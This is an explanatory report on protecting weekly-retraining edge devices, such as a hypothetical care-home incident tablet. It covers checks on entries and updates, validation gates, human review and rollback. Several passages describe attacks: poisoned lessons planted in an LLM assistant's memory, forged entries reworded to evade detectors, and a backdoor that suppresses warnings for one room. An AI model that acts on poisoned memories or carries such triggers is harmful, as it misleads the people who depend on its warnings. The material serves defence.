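A tablet that retrains every week learns from a winter's log before a manager has finished auditing it, but automatic checks can act sooner. A device can check each entry as it arrives, each batch before training on it, and each new model before switching to it. Reject On Negative Impact checked single messages in the spam filter, and Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification checks whole updates. Both judge data by how much they change the model. Other designs use evidence about where an entry came from, or test the finished model on cases left out of training.

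### Scoring a memory by its origin

In *Forget to Improve*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a provenance check on an assistant that learns without changing its weights. The assistant is a language model running on a small local computer. After a task, it writes a short lesson to a text store. When a similar task comes up, it retrieves the most relevant lessons and reads them along with the request.

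A false lesson is easier to remove than a false label, because someone can delete the lesson and later answers will no longer draw on it. Once a model has trained on a false label, the effect is mixed into its weights and there is no single entry to delete. The invented care-home tablet is like the assistant here, because deleting a false incident from its log corrects the rate exactly.

The advantage can disappear if the assistant keeps rewriting its memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes assistants that merged their experiences into general lessons. They grouped the wrong experiences together and carried errors from each lesson into the next. In the clearest case, an assistant got worse at the same problems its lessons came from, even though no one had attacked it. Once an assistant has merged a false entry with several true ones, deleting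 the false entry no longer removes its effect.

Wu and colleagues' system, CURATOR, gives every lesson a score:

score = (expected value − λ × expected harm) / size in bytes

A lesson has a higher value if the assistant is likely to retrieve it and it improves the assistant's answers. The harm includes a term for doubtful provenance, which depends on where the lesson came from, how far it has reinforced itself across sessions and how much it resembles an instruction. λ sets how heavily harm counts. The team fixed the provenance settings in advance, so an attacker can't shift them by feeding the device more data.

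To test the check, the team added poisoned lessons and measured how often they steered the assistant on tasks the attacker had chosen.

| Memory | Poisoned lessons | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 4 | 75% |
| CURATOR without the provenance term | 4 | 75% |
| CURATOR | 4 | 0% |
| CURATOR, when the attacker forges the origin | 15 | 30% |

CURATOR kept the poisoned lessons when it ran without the provenance term, because the attacker had written them to look useful. Adding the term kept attack success at zero even with 15 poisoned lessons, unless the attacker disguised them as the assistant's own experience. When the team ran the system on two robot arms and a hub that exchanged lessons over a wireless link, the check cut attack success from about 65% to 2% or 3%.

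The zero applies to the attacks the team tried, in which every poisoned lesson scored below the cut-off. A false incident report would be harder to catch because it comes from inside the home, often through a login that several carers share, and reads like any other report.

### Ordinary-looking false statements

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a test closer to false reporting, in which researchers filled an assistant's memory with plain false statements that contained no hidden instructions. The system's content screening could catch 83% of hidden instructions, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. Its defence at retrieval, as supplied, made no detectable difference either. The paper also warns that ranking by provenance can exclude an untrusted memory when a moderately similar trusted one exists. In a care home, this could exclude a new agency worker's report of a fall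 because a permanent carer had recorded a quiet evening.

Rewording can also defeat checks that look for signs of forgery in the text. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), an automated attacker received the list of signs that an earlier defence looked for and reworded its forged entries to avoid them. The defence then gave no protection. The paper proposes checking each entry against a separate record of what happened, which takes microseconds.

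A care home has some records of this kind. The rota might show that the carer named on a report was off duty, or the admissions book might show that the resident was in hospital. Neither can show whether a resident who was in the lounge that evening fell. Checks on entries also can't detect incidents that nobody reported.

### Filtering images that a model labelled itself

A check on a whole batch can discard doubtful cases before training. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) tested such a check on two factory inspection systems, one for the printing on wooden popsicle sticks and the other for glass bottles. Both used neural networks to sort photographs into good and defective products, and both had become less accurate after installation. To retrain the networks without paying people to label new photographs, the team used the networks' own predictions as labels.

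That risks training a network on its own mistakes, so the team filtered the photographs twice. They first adjusted the network's confidence scores to match how often it was right on earlier test images, then dropped photographs with low scores. Next, they compressed each remaining photograph into a short list of numbers describing its content and colours, and dropped those that differed too much from the original training images. To tune this drift filter, they blurred, brightened and sharpened original images, and chose settings that accepted mild changes and rejected severe ones.

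The team had true labels for the production photographs, so they could count the errors that got through. The percentages of wrong labels below are calculated from those counts.

| | Sticks | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before filtering | 24% | 33% |
| Wrong labels after the confidence filter | 20% | 32% |
| Wrong labels after both filters | 15% | 15% |
| Photographs kept after both filters | 59% | 37% |

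Abbassi and colleagues report that photographs still wrongly labelled after filtering made up less than 9% of all production photographs. Among the photographs used for retraining, about 15% had the wrong label. The confidence filter removed few errors because the networks' confidence scores were often high even when they were wrong. The drift filter removed more, but it also discarded many photographs with correct labels.

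The team then compared retraining on everything with retraining on the filtered photographs. The scores are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision in one number.

| Retraining data | Sticks, original images | Sticks, production | Bottles, original images | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| All production photographs | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
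| Filtered photographs | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Filtering clearly beat retraining on everything, especially for the bottles, where unfiltered retraining made the network worse on both sets. The reported gain of up to 14% is the stick network's rise of 13.9 percentage points; the bottle network gained 2.5 points. Both gains may be slightly overstated, because the production test included photographs the network had just trained on.

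The drift filter excluded most of the bottles with a new kind of defect, an open mark in the glass. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not learn such defects however often the factory repeated it, so someone would have to label them.

Where staff often leave incidents out, a filter on the tablet that discarded any human entry contradicting a confident prediction could keep the false "quiet" labels and throw out correct reports. The methods that check a label against its neighbours could make the same mistakes.

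### A useful update that failed the old test

The stick factory's engineers required an F1 score of at least 90% on the original images before installing a model. The retrained network scored 88.0%. A validation gate with that rule would have rejected it and kept the existing network, which scored 45.8% in production.

Abbassi and colleagues recommend installing the update anyway, because the next production images will probably resemble the latest ones. But the images had changed because a damaged ink dispenser was smudging the prints, so the old network would probably be better again once the dispenser was repaired.

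Averaging the two scores would hide this choice. With equal weights, the average is 73.9% with the update and 69.5% without it. If the original images count for more than about 73% of the average, the score is higher without the update. The right weight depends on when someone will mend the printer, which can't be determined from the photographs. A gate should therefore report results on old and recent cases separately. In a care home, old cases matter less if the frailer residents have moved in permanently than if they are staying for two weeks while another home is closed.

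### Promoting a challenger

*ExLightNet* (Iftikhar, Rafiq and Hassan, 2026) describes a fuller procedure for approving updates. Its model is a 37-kilobyte neural network that runs on a gateway and looks for attacks in the traffic of smart-home devices. The plan is to retrain it every three months, or sooner if its performance drops or a new kind of attack appears. The retrained model (the challenger) replaces the installed one (the champion) only if it has higher recall and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for 12 kinds of traffic) and stays within limits on speed and size. Otherwise the champion stays and the system logs the attempt.

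The macro-F1 requirement blocks a challenger that labels all traffic as an attack. A gate based on recall alone would pass it, and would also have passed the poisoned spam filters.

A successful challenger goes first to a small group of gateways, where the system compares its live results with the champion's on the same traffic. If the challenger does worse, those gateways automatically return to the champion. A care home with one tablet has no such group, but it could run the challenger in the background for a few weeks without showing its warnings to staff. Iftikhar and colleagues have not yet tried their procedure over a long period in production.

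Their results suggest that the rule "higher score wins" will sometimes promote a challenger by luck. They trained the network three times from different random starting points, and its macro-F1 averaged 0.835 with a standard deviation of 0.023. A challenger could therefore beat the champion by two points without having learned anything new. The rarest attacks had five or fewer test examples each. A model that catches 80% of such attacks would catch all five examples of one type about a third of the time.

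### How many incidents a gate needs

A small home has the same problem with all its incidents. Suppose the current model's recall is known to be 90% and the home wants to block an update whose recall has dropped to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a model that is still at 90%, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting one at 80%, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation gives

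incidents needed = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The multiplier 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. This table uses exact probabilities to show what smaller reference sets can do.

| True incidents in the reference set | Reject if the update misses | Chance of rejecting a model with 90% recall | Chance of rejecting a model with 80% recall |
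|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more | 1% | 12% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 40 | 8 or more | 4% | 56% |
| 70 | 12 or more | 4% | 77% |

If incidents happen on one evening in ten, collecting 70 for testing would take 700 evenings, or nearly two years, and the device could not train on any of them. If the home set aside only one incident in five, collecting 70 would take almost ten years. The same 700 evenings would include about 630 quiet ones, enough for a fairly precise estimate of the false alarm rate.

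This gate approves an update unless there is evidence against it. A more cautious home could require evidence that recall is above 80%. With the same error rate and power, that takes about 83 incidents if the model's true recall is 90%. With only ten incidents, this stricter gate would block every update, because a model with 80% recall would catch all ten 11% of the time, so even a perfect score would leave too much doubt. The first gate would approve nearly every update on the same ten incidents.

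The home won't know the current model's recall exactly either. Testing both models on the same incidents helps because only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. If the update newly misses 12% of incidents and newly catches 2%, detecting the 10-point drop in recall takes about 85 incidents. Testing the models on separate sets would take about 157 incidents per set.

Stricter guarantees need far more data. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, 2019) calculated that measuring a model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, takes more than 46,000 labelled cases by a standard formula. They found ways to cut this number by up to a factor of 100 for some common tests. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users, because two to four engineers can produce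 that many in a day at two seconds each. Labelling falls would take longer, because nobody can establish in two seconds whether an unrecorded fall happened.

Their system can also limit the share of predictions that an update changes. Counting changed predictions requires no labels, so even a small home could do it. For rare events, though, the limit gives little protection. In 1,000 shifts with 100 incidents, changing 2% of predictions could make the model miss 20 incidents it previously caught, cutting recall from 90% to 70%.

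### Cases that the old model caught

An update can raise recall and still miss incidents that its predecessor caught. Suppose the old model catches 80 of 100 incidents. The new one catches 10 of the 20 that the old one missed, but misses 6 of the 80 that it caught. Recall rises to 84%, because

change in recall = share newly caught − share newly missed

The update would pass a check on recall alone. But if all six newly missed incidents happened on one corridor, where staff have come to rely on the warnings, that corridor would become less safe.

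Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured how often an updated detector misses malicious phone apps that the previous version caught. One of their collections held 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. They updated a detector on each new three months of apps and compared every version with the one before. With two common methods for preventing forgetting, an average of about 3.4% of the malicious apps in the tests were caught by the previous version but missed by the new one. Retraining on all the data so far reduced this to 1.2%, which is another reason for a tablet to keep its whole log if the log is small.

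The team then added a penalty to training that discourages the new model from departing from the old one's outputs, particularly on cases the old one got right. Because the penalty limits how much the model changes, it also limits how much the model learns from each update. For one method, the share newly missed fell from 3.4% to 1.2%, while recall on past and current apps fell from 83.9% to 83.1%. On another, larger collection, the share newly missed fell less, from 2.9% to 1.8%, and recall fell more, from 85.0% to 81.2%.

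Listing the newly missed incidents and having someone look for what they have in common would be more practical than rejecting every update that has any. If each of 70 reference incidents had an independent 3.4% chance of being newly missed, there would typically be two or three to review, and a rule allowing none would pass only about 9% of updates.

### Many small steps down

A gate that tolerates small drops in recall has a different weakness, because the drops can add up. Suppose it allows each update to have up to two percentage points less recall than its predecessor, since small differences are often due to chance. Five updates could then lower recall from 90% to 80%, and each would pass.

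Statisticians call it bio-creep when a new drug that is almost as good as the last one becomes the standard for testing the next. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Each proposed update lowered either recall or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating between the two. The approval check tolerated losses of up to five points.

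| What the gate compared each update with | Approved versions, including the original | Final recall |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 1 | 78.8% |
| The latest approved version | About 10 | 71.5% |
| The original version | About 2 | 77.9% |
| Every approved version | About 2 | 77.8% |

Comparing updates only with the original worked well here because the original was the best version. In another simulation, the original was weak, and later versions improved before their performance began to fluctuate. The gate that compared updates only with the original then approved updates that were much worse than the best version so far. Its final recall was 74.9%, compared with 79.9% for the gate that compared each update with every approved version.

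Storing every approved version of a tablet's model would take little space, but the home may not have enough incidents for the comparisons to show a difference.

### Reference sets that wear out or go stale

A reference set becomes less informative each time someone uses its results to choose the next model. Suppose an update with 80% recall fails the gate with 70 incidents, and the device retrains from a new random starting point and tries again. Each attempt has a 23% chance of passing by luck. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be 73%. Because the attempts are tested on the same incidents, they are not independent, and the real chance is between 23% and 73%.

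Renggli and colleagues give a formula for a set that has to last for *H* tests when the developer sees each pass or fail:

cases needed = (ln(1/δ) + *H* × ln 2) / (2 × ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error in the accuracy estimate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The ln 2 appears because *H* pass-or-fail results can form 2 to the power *H* different sequences, and the guarantee must hold for every one. With δ at 1 in 10,000, 32 tests require 6,279 cases for a permitted error of five percentage points and almost 157,000 for an error of one point. After the last test, their system signals that a new set is needed and releases the old one to the developers.

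In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) looked for methods that suit smaller medical datasets. A simple correction would divide the 5% error allowance among all the tests that might occur. Five updates can lead to 31 possible tests, depending on which updates pass, so each test would get only 0.16% and few good updates would pass. The team's methods carry the allowance from each approved update over to later tests, and account for the tendency of successive models to make similar errors. In experiments, they kept bad approvals within the limit and approved substantially more good updates than earlier approaches.

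None of these corrections helps if the reference cases no longer resemble current ones. On the larger collection of phone apps, Ghiani and colleagues' detector, retrained on all data so far, caught 92% of malicious apps from past and current periods but only 71% from current and later ones. A reference set of old apps would have overstated how well the detector handled new ones. The gap should be smaller in care homes, because residents don't change to evade a model as malware does. But a home's reference set could still consist mostly of people who no longer live there.

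Testing only on recent cases can also mislead. In the 2019 simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon, the better model changed over time, as it might with the seasons, and each proposed model was worse on average than the current one. Even the gate that compared updates with every approved version let bad models through while they were temporarily performing well. Recall averaged 68.7% over the run, compared with 71.2% when the first model was left in place. A home whose incidents rise every winter should therefore keep test cases from all seasons and replace the oldest gradually.

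The new cases must not come straight from the log that the device trains on. Abbassi and colleagues put a fifth of their filtered photographs, labelled by the network itself, into the set they used to check it during retraining. If about 15% of those labels were wrong, as in the filtered photographs as a whole, a perfect network would have appeared to misclassify about 15% of those photographs. In a care home, incidents that staff never report would be missing from both the training data and the reference set, so a model could miss such incidents and still get a perfect score. Audited shifts are a better source, although a small home would collect incidents slowly that way.

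### A trigger that is missing from the test

Even a fresh and accurate reference set can fail to reveal a backdoor. Suppose the tablet's model never warns about room 12 but catches 90% of incidents elsewhere. If 3 of the 70 reference incidents happened in room 12, the model will miss those 3 and about 7 others. The gate rejects an update only at 12 or more misses, so this one would probably pass. If none of the reference incidents happened in room 12, the backdoor would not affect the score.

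Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when a system becomes much easier to attack. For the assistant with stored lessons, removing CURATOR's provenance term changed task accuracy only from 60.5% to 60.4% but raised attack success from zero to 75%.

The home could look for a trigger in a particular field without waiting for more incidents. For example, it could rerun the model on the 70 reference cases with each of 20 room numbers, changing nothing else. A tablet could make these 1,400 predictions in moments. If the warnings disappeared whenever the room number was 12, someone could check whether that room was safer or the entries about it were false. Testing every combination of room, day of the week and three shifts would take 29,400 predictions, which is still a small job. But if the form has a free-text box, the trigger could be any phrase, and nobody could try them all.

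## Human review and rollback when an update goes wrong

A harmful update can pass every test before release, as the backdoor for room 12 would if the reference set held no incidents from that room. Someone then has to notice the harm and roll back the update. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for supervising a model that keeps learning. The researchers work for the US Navy and intend the framework for camera software that tracks activity on the decks of aircraft carriers.

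### The Navy's framework

Several small neural networks classify each incoming image and attach trust scores to their answers. A manager network combines the answers, giving more weight to those with better scores. A separate detector uses autoencoders, the kind of network in the vibration monitor, to measure how unfamiliar the image is. A runtime monitor compares the trust scores with the system's requirements and retests the networks on stored images to check for forgetting. If the results are not good enough, it can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

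Nobody labels the live images, so the framework cannot measure accuracy directly and needs trust scores instead. These include the distance to the nearest training image, whether similar training images have the same label, and the gap between a network's top two predictions.

Each network has two sets of weights, one that keeps learning and one that changes only at an update. The learning set replaces the other when all of these conditions hold:

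1. A human supervisor approves, unless someone has switched that requirement off.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The old weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the system's settings give priority to performance.

The team tested parts of the framework on small pictures of rotated digits. After training on 80 digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, a network correctly classified every test digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. In further tests, the team increased the rotation step by step. Retraining kept accuracy higher for longer when the data changed slowly and the system quickly replaced its old training examples, but it made no significant difference when the data changed fast. These results are averages of three runs on toy images, and the team did not test the parts meant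 to predict future performance and certify the system.

Trust scores dropped along with accuracy in those tests, but they might not on the invented care-home tablet. If carers stopped reporting incidents, a retrained model would become more confident that evenings were quiet, and its scores could stay high while it missed more falls. The framework also adds images it has labelled with high confidence to its training data, so it could train on its own mistakes, as the factory inspection networks did.

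*CENTRY* (2026) describes a newer monitoring method that combines model-generated labels with a small set of true ones. The method calculates a lower bound on the current error rate and raises an alarm when errors become too common, with a guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm. A care home could take the true labels from audited shifts, though it would have few of them.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, compared a validation gate with rollback on a simulated two-armed robot. They replaced twelve updates, three in each of four runs, with deliberately damaged versions. The gate stopped all twelve, which proves little because the team had made the damage severe enough to almost guarantee it. The gate also blocked 22.5% of the undamaged updates. In the rollback test, the software installed every update and rolled back if performance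 fell more than 15% below the median of the previous three versions. Rollback caught every damaged version in three runs and none in the fourth. It also could not start until the robot had performed badly.

In another simulation, described in *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) disturbed a robot's sensors, motors or surroundings after an update. Rollback restored a safe, working state in about 80% of attempts. Automatic certification has less support than rollback. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond, found little direct evidence for it in systems that keep updating.

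### Sending examples to a person

The Navy's supervisor approves whole updates, whereas in a method called Live Learning, a person labels individual examples. Sturzinger, Harkes and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Edge-Based Live Learning for Robot Survival* using Hawk, an open-source system for drones and other remote devices. A device starts with a weak model, scores incoming images and sends the highest-scoring ones to a distant person first. The labels go back to the device, and Hawk trains and installs another model once it has enough new examples of the target.

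In a simulated search for roundabouts in aerial images, seven devices processed 252,225 image tiles and sent 4,117 of them (1.6%) for labelling. These included 272 of the 336 tiles that showed a roundabout. Hawk installed its first new model after 146 seconds. The area under the precision-recall curve, an accuracy measure suited to rare targets, rose from 0.20 at the start to 0.62 at the end. Software rather than a person supplied the correct label after one second, so the experiment did not test slow or mistaken reviewers.

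In *Integrating NLP and Ensemble Learning into Next-Generation Firewalls for Robust Malware Detection*, Moila and Velempini (2026) propose stricter control over what a device learns. Their firewall runs at the edge of a network and holds back traffic that looks suspicious but it cannot classify confidently. A security analyst examines a description of that traffic. Only labels the analyst confirms enter a small local buffer, which is used to update a lightweight part of the model. A central server retrains the full model on a schedule, such as weekly. Moila and Velempini tested the classifier on stored data but did not test this procedure, and they give no figures for the analyst's workload or delay.

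Hawk is less strict, because it also learns from labels that its own model generates. In both designs, a reviewer may never see the cases that the model confidently gets wrong. If Hawk gives an image of a roundabout a low score, the image stays on the device unless a later model scores it higher. The firewall lets through an attack that it confidently classifies as harmless. On the tablet, an unreported fall would look the same as an evening without an incident. Reviewers should therefore also see some cases picked at random.

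Waiting for confirmation would also delay honest reports, by up to seven days if a manager reviewed entries once a week. Training on entries every night without waiting would let a false report affect the warnings for just as long.

### How many reports one person can check

A human reviewer needs much longer than the one second per image assumed in Hawk's simulation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each check took about 55 seconds. At that speed, labelling Hawk's 4,117 images would take 63 hours instead of 69 minutes.

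The participants caught 82% of the errors in which someone had altered the digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for what counted. These rates allow a rough estimate for incident reports. If a reviewer picks entries at random,

share of false entries caught = share of entries checked × chance of recognising a false one

Suppose one person spends ten hours a week reviewing logs from 50 care homes. Each home logs three shifts a day, which makes 1,050 entries a week.

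| Time per entry | Entries checked | False entries caught if they are easy to recognise | False entries caught if they are hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | 654 (62%) | 51% | 19% |
| 15 minutes | 40 (4%) | 3% | 1% |

The second row is more realistic because someone checking a fall has to read the care notes and perhaps phone the carer, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had the table with the correct answer in front of them.

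Reviewing a sample of 40 entries removes hardly any false ones, but it can reveal that something is wrong. If 30 of the 1,050 entries are false, the reviewer has about a 61% chance of catching at least one when they are easy to recognise, and about a 30% chance when they are hard to recognise. After catching one, the reviewer can use provenance records to look up everything else entered from the same login.

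An attacker can also waste the reviewer's time. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) includes administrators' attention among the resources an attacker may try to exhaust. Another 1,000 harmless entries would cut the share of entries the reviewer can check from 4% to 2%.

Review is easier for a manager with only one home. About two of the home's 21 weekly entries would be incidents, and checking both would take half an hour. Checking the 19 quiet shifts as well would take nearly five more hours.

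### Reviewers who accept what the system suggests

A reviewer who sees the system's answer first tends to agree with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

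People sometimes accept a suggestion they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, invented cases with AI recommendations. The clinicians trusted the incorrect recommendations less than the correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones.

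People may challenge a colleague more readily than a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers in the experiment were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it.

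In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Because extra work discourages corrections, rejecting an entry on a tablet should take no more taps than approving it.

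Reviewers' agreement can also make a model look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Scoring the model against those labels raised its F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) by as much as 0.56 for some categories. A care home that built its reference set by having staff approve the tablet's predictions would inflate its test results in the same way.

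Other studies are more favourable. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* found that feedback from a poorly performing AI still improved diagnoses overall. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, far less than in the mammogram experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance in ten, but also clinicians who dismissed useful alerts or lost trust after seeing a few errors. Training staff simply to distrust the tablet could therefore make them ignore good warnings.

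One remedy for over-reliance is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that measures of this kind have reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have. But it also cites a study in which three such measures failed. The 373 people in that study judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, which is the closest task here to the tablet's.

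Showing reviewers the model's answer after they have made their own judgement can also help them find labels they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelling large batches of text were usually right when they applied a label, but for most labels they missed many of the texts that needed it, often about half. Reviewers saw the model's output only after judging the texts themselves, and it revealed some of these omissions. Similarly, a tablet could show a manager a shift that was logged as quiet but has care notes mentioning a bruise.

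### What a rollback has to restore

When reviewers find a bad update, reinstalling the previous model works only if the device has also kept several other things.

| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Earlier model versions, with their dates | The device has nothing to go back to |
| A list of the entries behind each version | Nobody can tell which versions learned from a bad entry |
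| The warning threshold used with each version | The old model may warn far too often or hardly ever |
| The replay buffer from the time of each version | The next update rehearses the bad examples again |

The threshold is easy to overlook in a rollback. Suppose the old model warned at scores above 0.3, and the home raised the threshold to 0.6 because an update doubled all the scores. If the home then restores the old model but leaves the threshold at 0.6, it loses every warning with a score between 0.3 and 0.6.

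Other records that remain after a rollback can affect later decisions. In the simulation of damaged updates, Qin and colleagues restored old versions without rebuilding the record of each module's best past performance. The software could then compare a new module's performance with that of a module the rollback had removed.

The firewall design covers part of the table. It logs a cryptographic hash of each version (a short code that would reveal any change to the file) and automatically returns to the last stable version if false alarms surge. But a model that classified every attack as harmless would raise no false alarms and so never trigger a rollback. Qin and colleagues made a similar mistake with a safety shield for their robots. It prevented at least 98% of rule violations on five of six tasks, but did so by blocking so many movements that the robots never completed a task. A rollback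 trigger for the tablet should therefore also count missed incidents, which requires audits.

Moila and Velempini's rollback procedure does not include clearing the local buffer, so labels that an analyst confirmed by mistake could return at the next update. The tablet, for example, warns when the estimated incident rate is above 8%, and someone has added 20 shifts falsely logged as quiet. If an analyst confirmed those logs and they stayed in the buffer after a rollback, the tablet could retrain on them and again underestimate the rate.

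| Step | Incidents in the log | Model's estimate | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false entries | 4 in 40 | 10% | On |
| After retraining on them | 4 in 60 | 6.7% | Off |
| Old model restored, log unchanged | 4 in 60 | 10% | On |
| Next retraining, after ten honest shifts with one incident | 5 in 70 | 7.1% | Off |
| The same retraining with the false entries deleted | 5 in 50 | 10% | On |

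Restoring the model brings the warning back only until the next retraining. The home has to pause retraining until someone has cleaned the log.

### Late discovery and devices that are offline

A tablet that retrains weekly and keeps its last four versions can go back only a month. If false entries began ten weeks ago, all four versions were trained on them. The device should keep versions for at least as long as a bad entry might go unnoticed. Old versions of a small model take little space. A year of weekly copies of the 37-kilobyte network that detects attacks on smart-home devices would fill less than two megabytes.

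Automatic triggers are poor at detecting slow damage. Suppose performance drops by 4% a week and, as in the robot simulation, a rollback is triggered when performance falls more than 15% below the median of the previous three versions. The median is always the score of the version from two weeks earlier, so the measured fall is about 8% and the trigger never fires. After ten weeks, performance is down by a third. Comparing each version with a fixed early one would reveal the decline, although it might also trigger a rollback when the residents had changed.

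A central server can withdraw a bad version, but it cannot reach a tablet that is offline. The tablet keeps using the bad model and may go on retraining it. When it reconnects, it needs to receive instructions on which version to restore and which entries to delete before it sends anything to other devices. Until then it needs a local fallback, such as stopping retraining after a fixed number of days without contact or letting the manager restore an earlier version by hand.

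None of this reverses what staff have already done. If the warning was off for ten weeks, the home may have scheduled fewer carers in the evenings, and someone has to review those rotas as well.

### When the old model no longer fits

Rolling back also discards anything the model has correctly learned since the earlier version. Suppose the tablet starts with records of 4 incidents in 40 shifts, and new residents then double the true rate to 20%. Over the next 40 shifts, staff correctly log 8 incidents, but someone also adds 20 false records of quiet shifts.

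| Choice | Incidents used | Estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the poisoned model | 12 in 100 | 12% | 20% |
| Restore the model from before the attack | 4 in 40 | 10% | 20% |
| Delete the false entries and retrain | 12 in 80 | 15% | 20% |

Here the rollback makes the estimate worse because it removes eight real incidents along with the false quiet shifts. Qin and colleagues point out that how well an old module works depends on its environment, which may have changed since the module was trained. A home should therefore test the old version on recent audited cases before reinstalling it, as it would test a new one.

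If neither version is good enough, the home can do without both for a while. *Towards Safe World Models* lists freezing learning, limiting where the system operates and requiring human review as alternatives to restoring an old version. The tablet could show its warning every evening until someone cleaned the log. That would take up staff time, and staff might start to ignore the warning.

### Removing what the model learned from bad entries

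Deleting the false entries and retraining from scratch produces the model the device would have had without them, apart from random variation in training. For a table of a few thousand shifts, this should take little time. With a larger model, the device can save work by restoring the last version from before the first false entry and repeating only the later updates, without the false entries. This requires the device to have kept the honest entries in order, along with the training settings.

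Approximate unlearning avoids this retraining by adjusting the current weights to cancel the influence of the deleted entries. For the tablet's single rate, with 1 for an incident and 0 for a quiet shift, the adjustment is

corrected estimate = current estimate + [sum of (current estimate − label) over the deleted entries] / number of entries left

In the example with 4 incidents in 60 shifts, the current estimate is 6.67%. Deleting the 20 false quiet shifts adds 20 × 6.67% / 40, or 3.33 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to exactly 10%.

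In a neural network, the same calculation gives only an approximation. The software has to account for how the error on the remaining data curves as each weight changes, rather than divide by a count, and that curvature changes as the weights move. The false entries also influenced every later update, because each update started from weights they had already shifted. The surest way to check the result is to compare it with a fully retrained model, but unlearning was supposed to avoid that retraining. Without that comparison, the home could test for particular bad behaviour, such as missing warnings for room 12, but passing the test would not prove that the model had lost everything it learned from the false entries.

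Neither method would work on the vibration monitor, which keeps no readings to delete.

Both methods also depend on someone finding the bad entries, and missing a few can matter. By Clarke and colleagues' formula, deleting 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned examples, but none of the 100,000 closely matching clean ones, would only reduce the unwanted behaviour from 76% to about 25%.

Deleting every false entry still leaves genuine records that the bad model has affected, because its warnings influence which incidents staff log. Suppose staff log 90% of incidents when a warning prompts them to check and 50% otherwise. If incidents happen on 10% of evenings, staff would log about six over 70 evenings with the warning on, and three or four with it off. If false entries had switched the warning off for those ten weeks, deleting them would not recover the missing reports. The home would also have to leave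 the ten weeks out of training, or search the care notes for incidents that nobody logged.

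## Rules for devices that keep learning

The care home and its supplier are mostly responsible for cleaning up after a bad update, but regulators may have a say in whether a device can retrain at all. They usually approve a finished product, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA generally requires a new submission to change a device after approval. A device that retrained every week could need 52 submissions a year.

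A 2022 law created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

### What the maker has to fix in advance

The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the new version still covers both automatic and manual changes, whether on every device or at a single site. A plan has three parts:

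1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and its limits.
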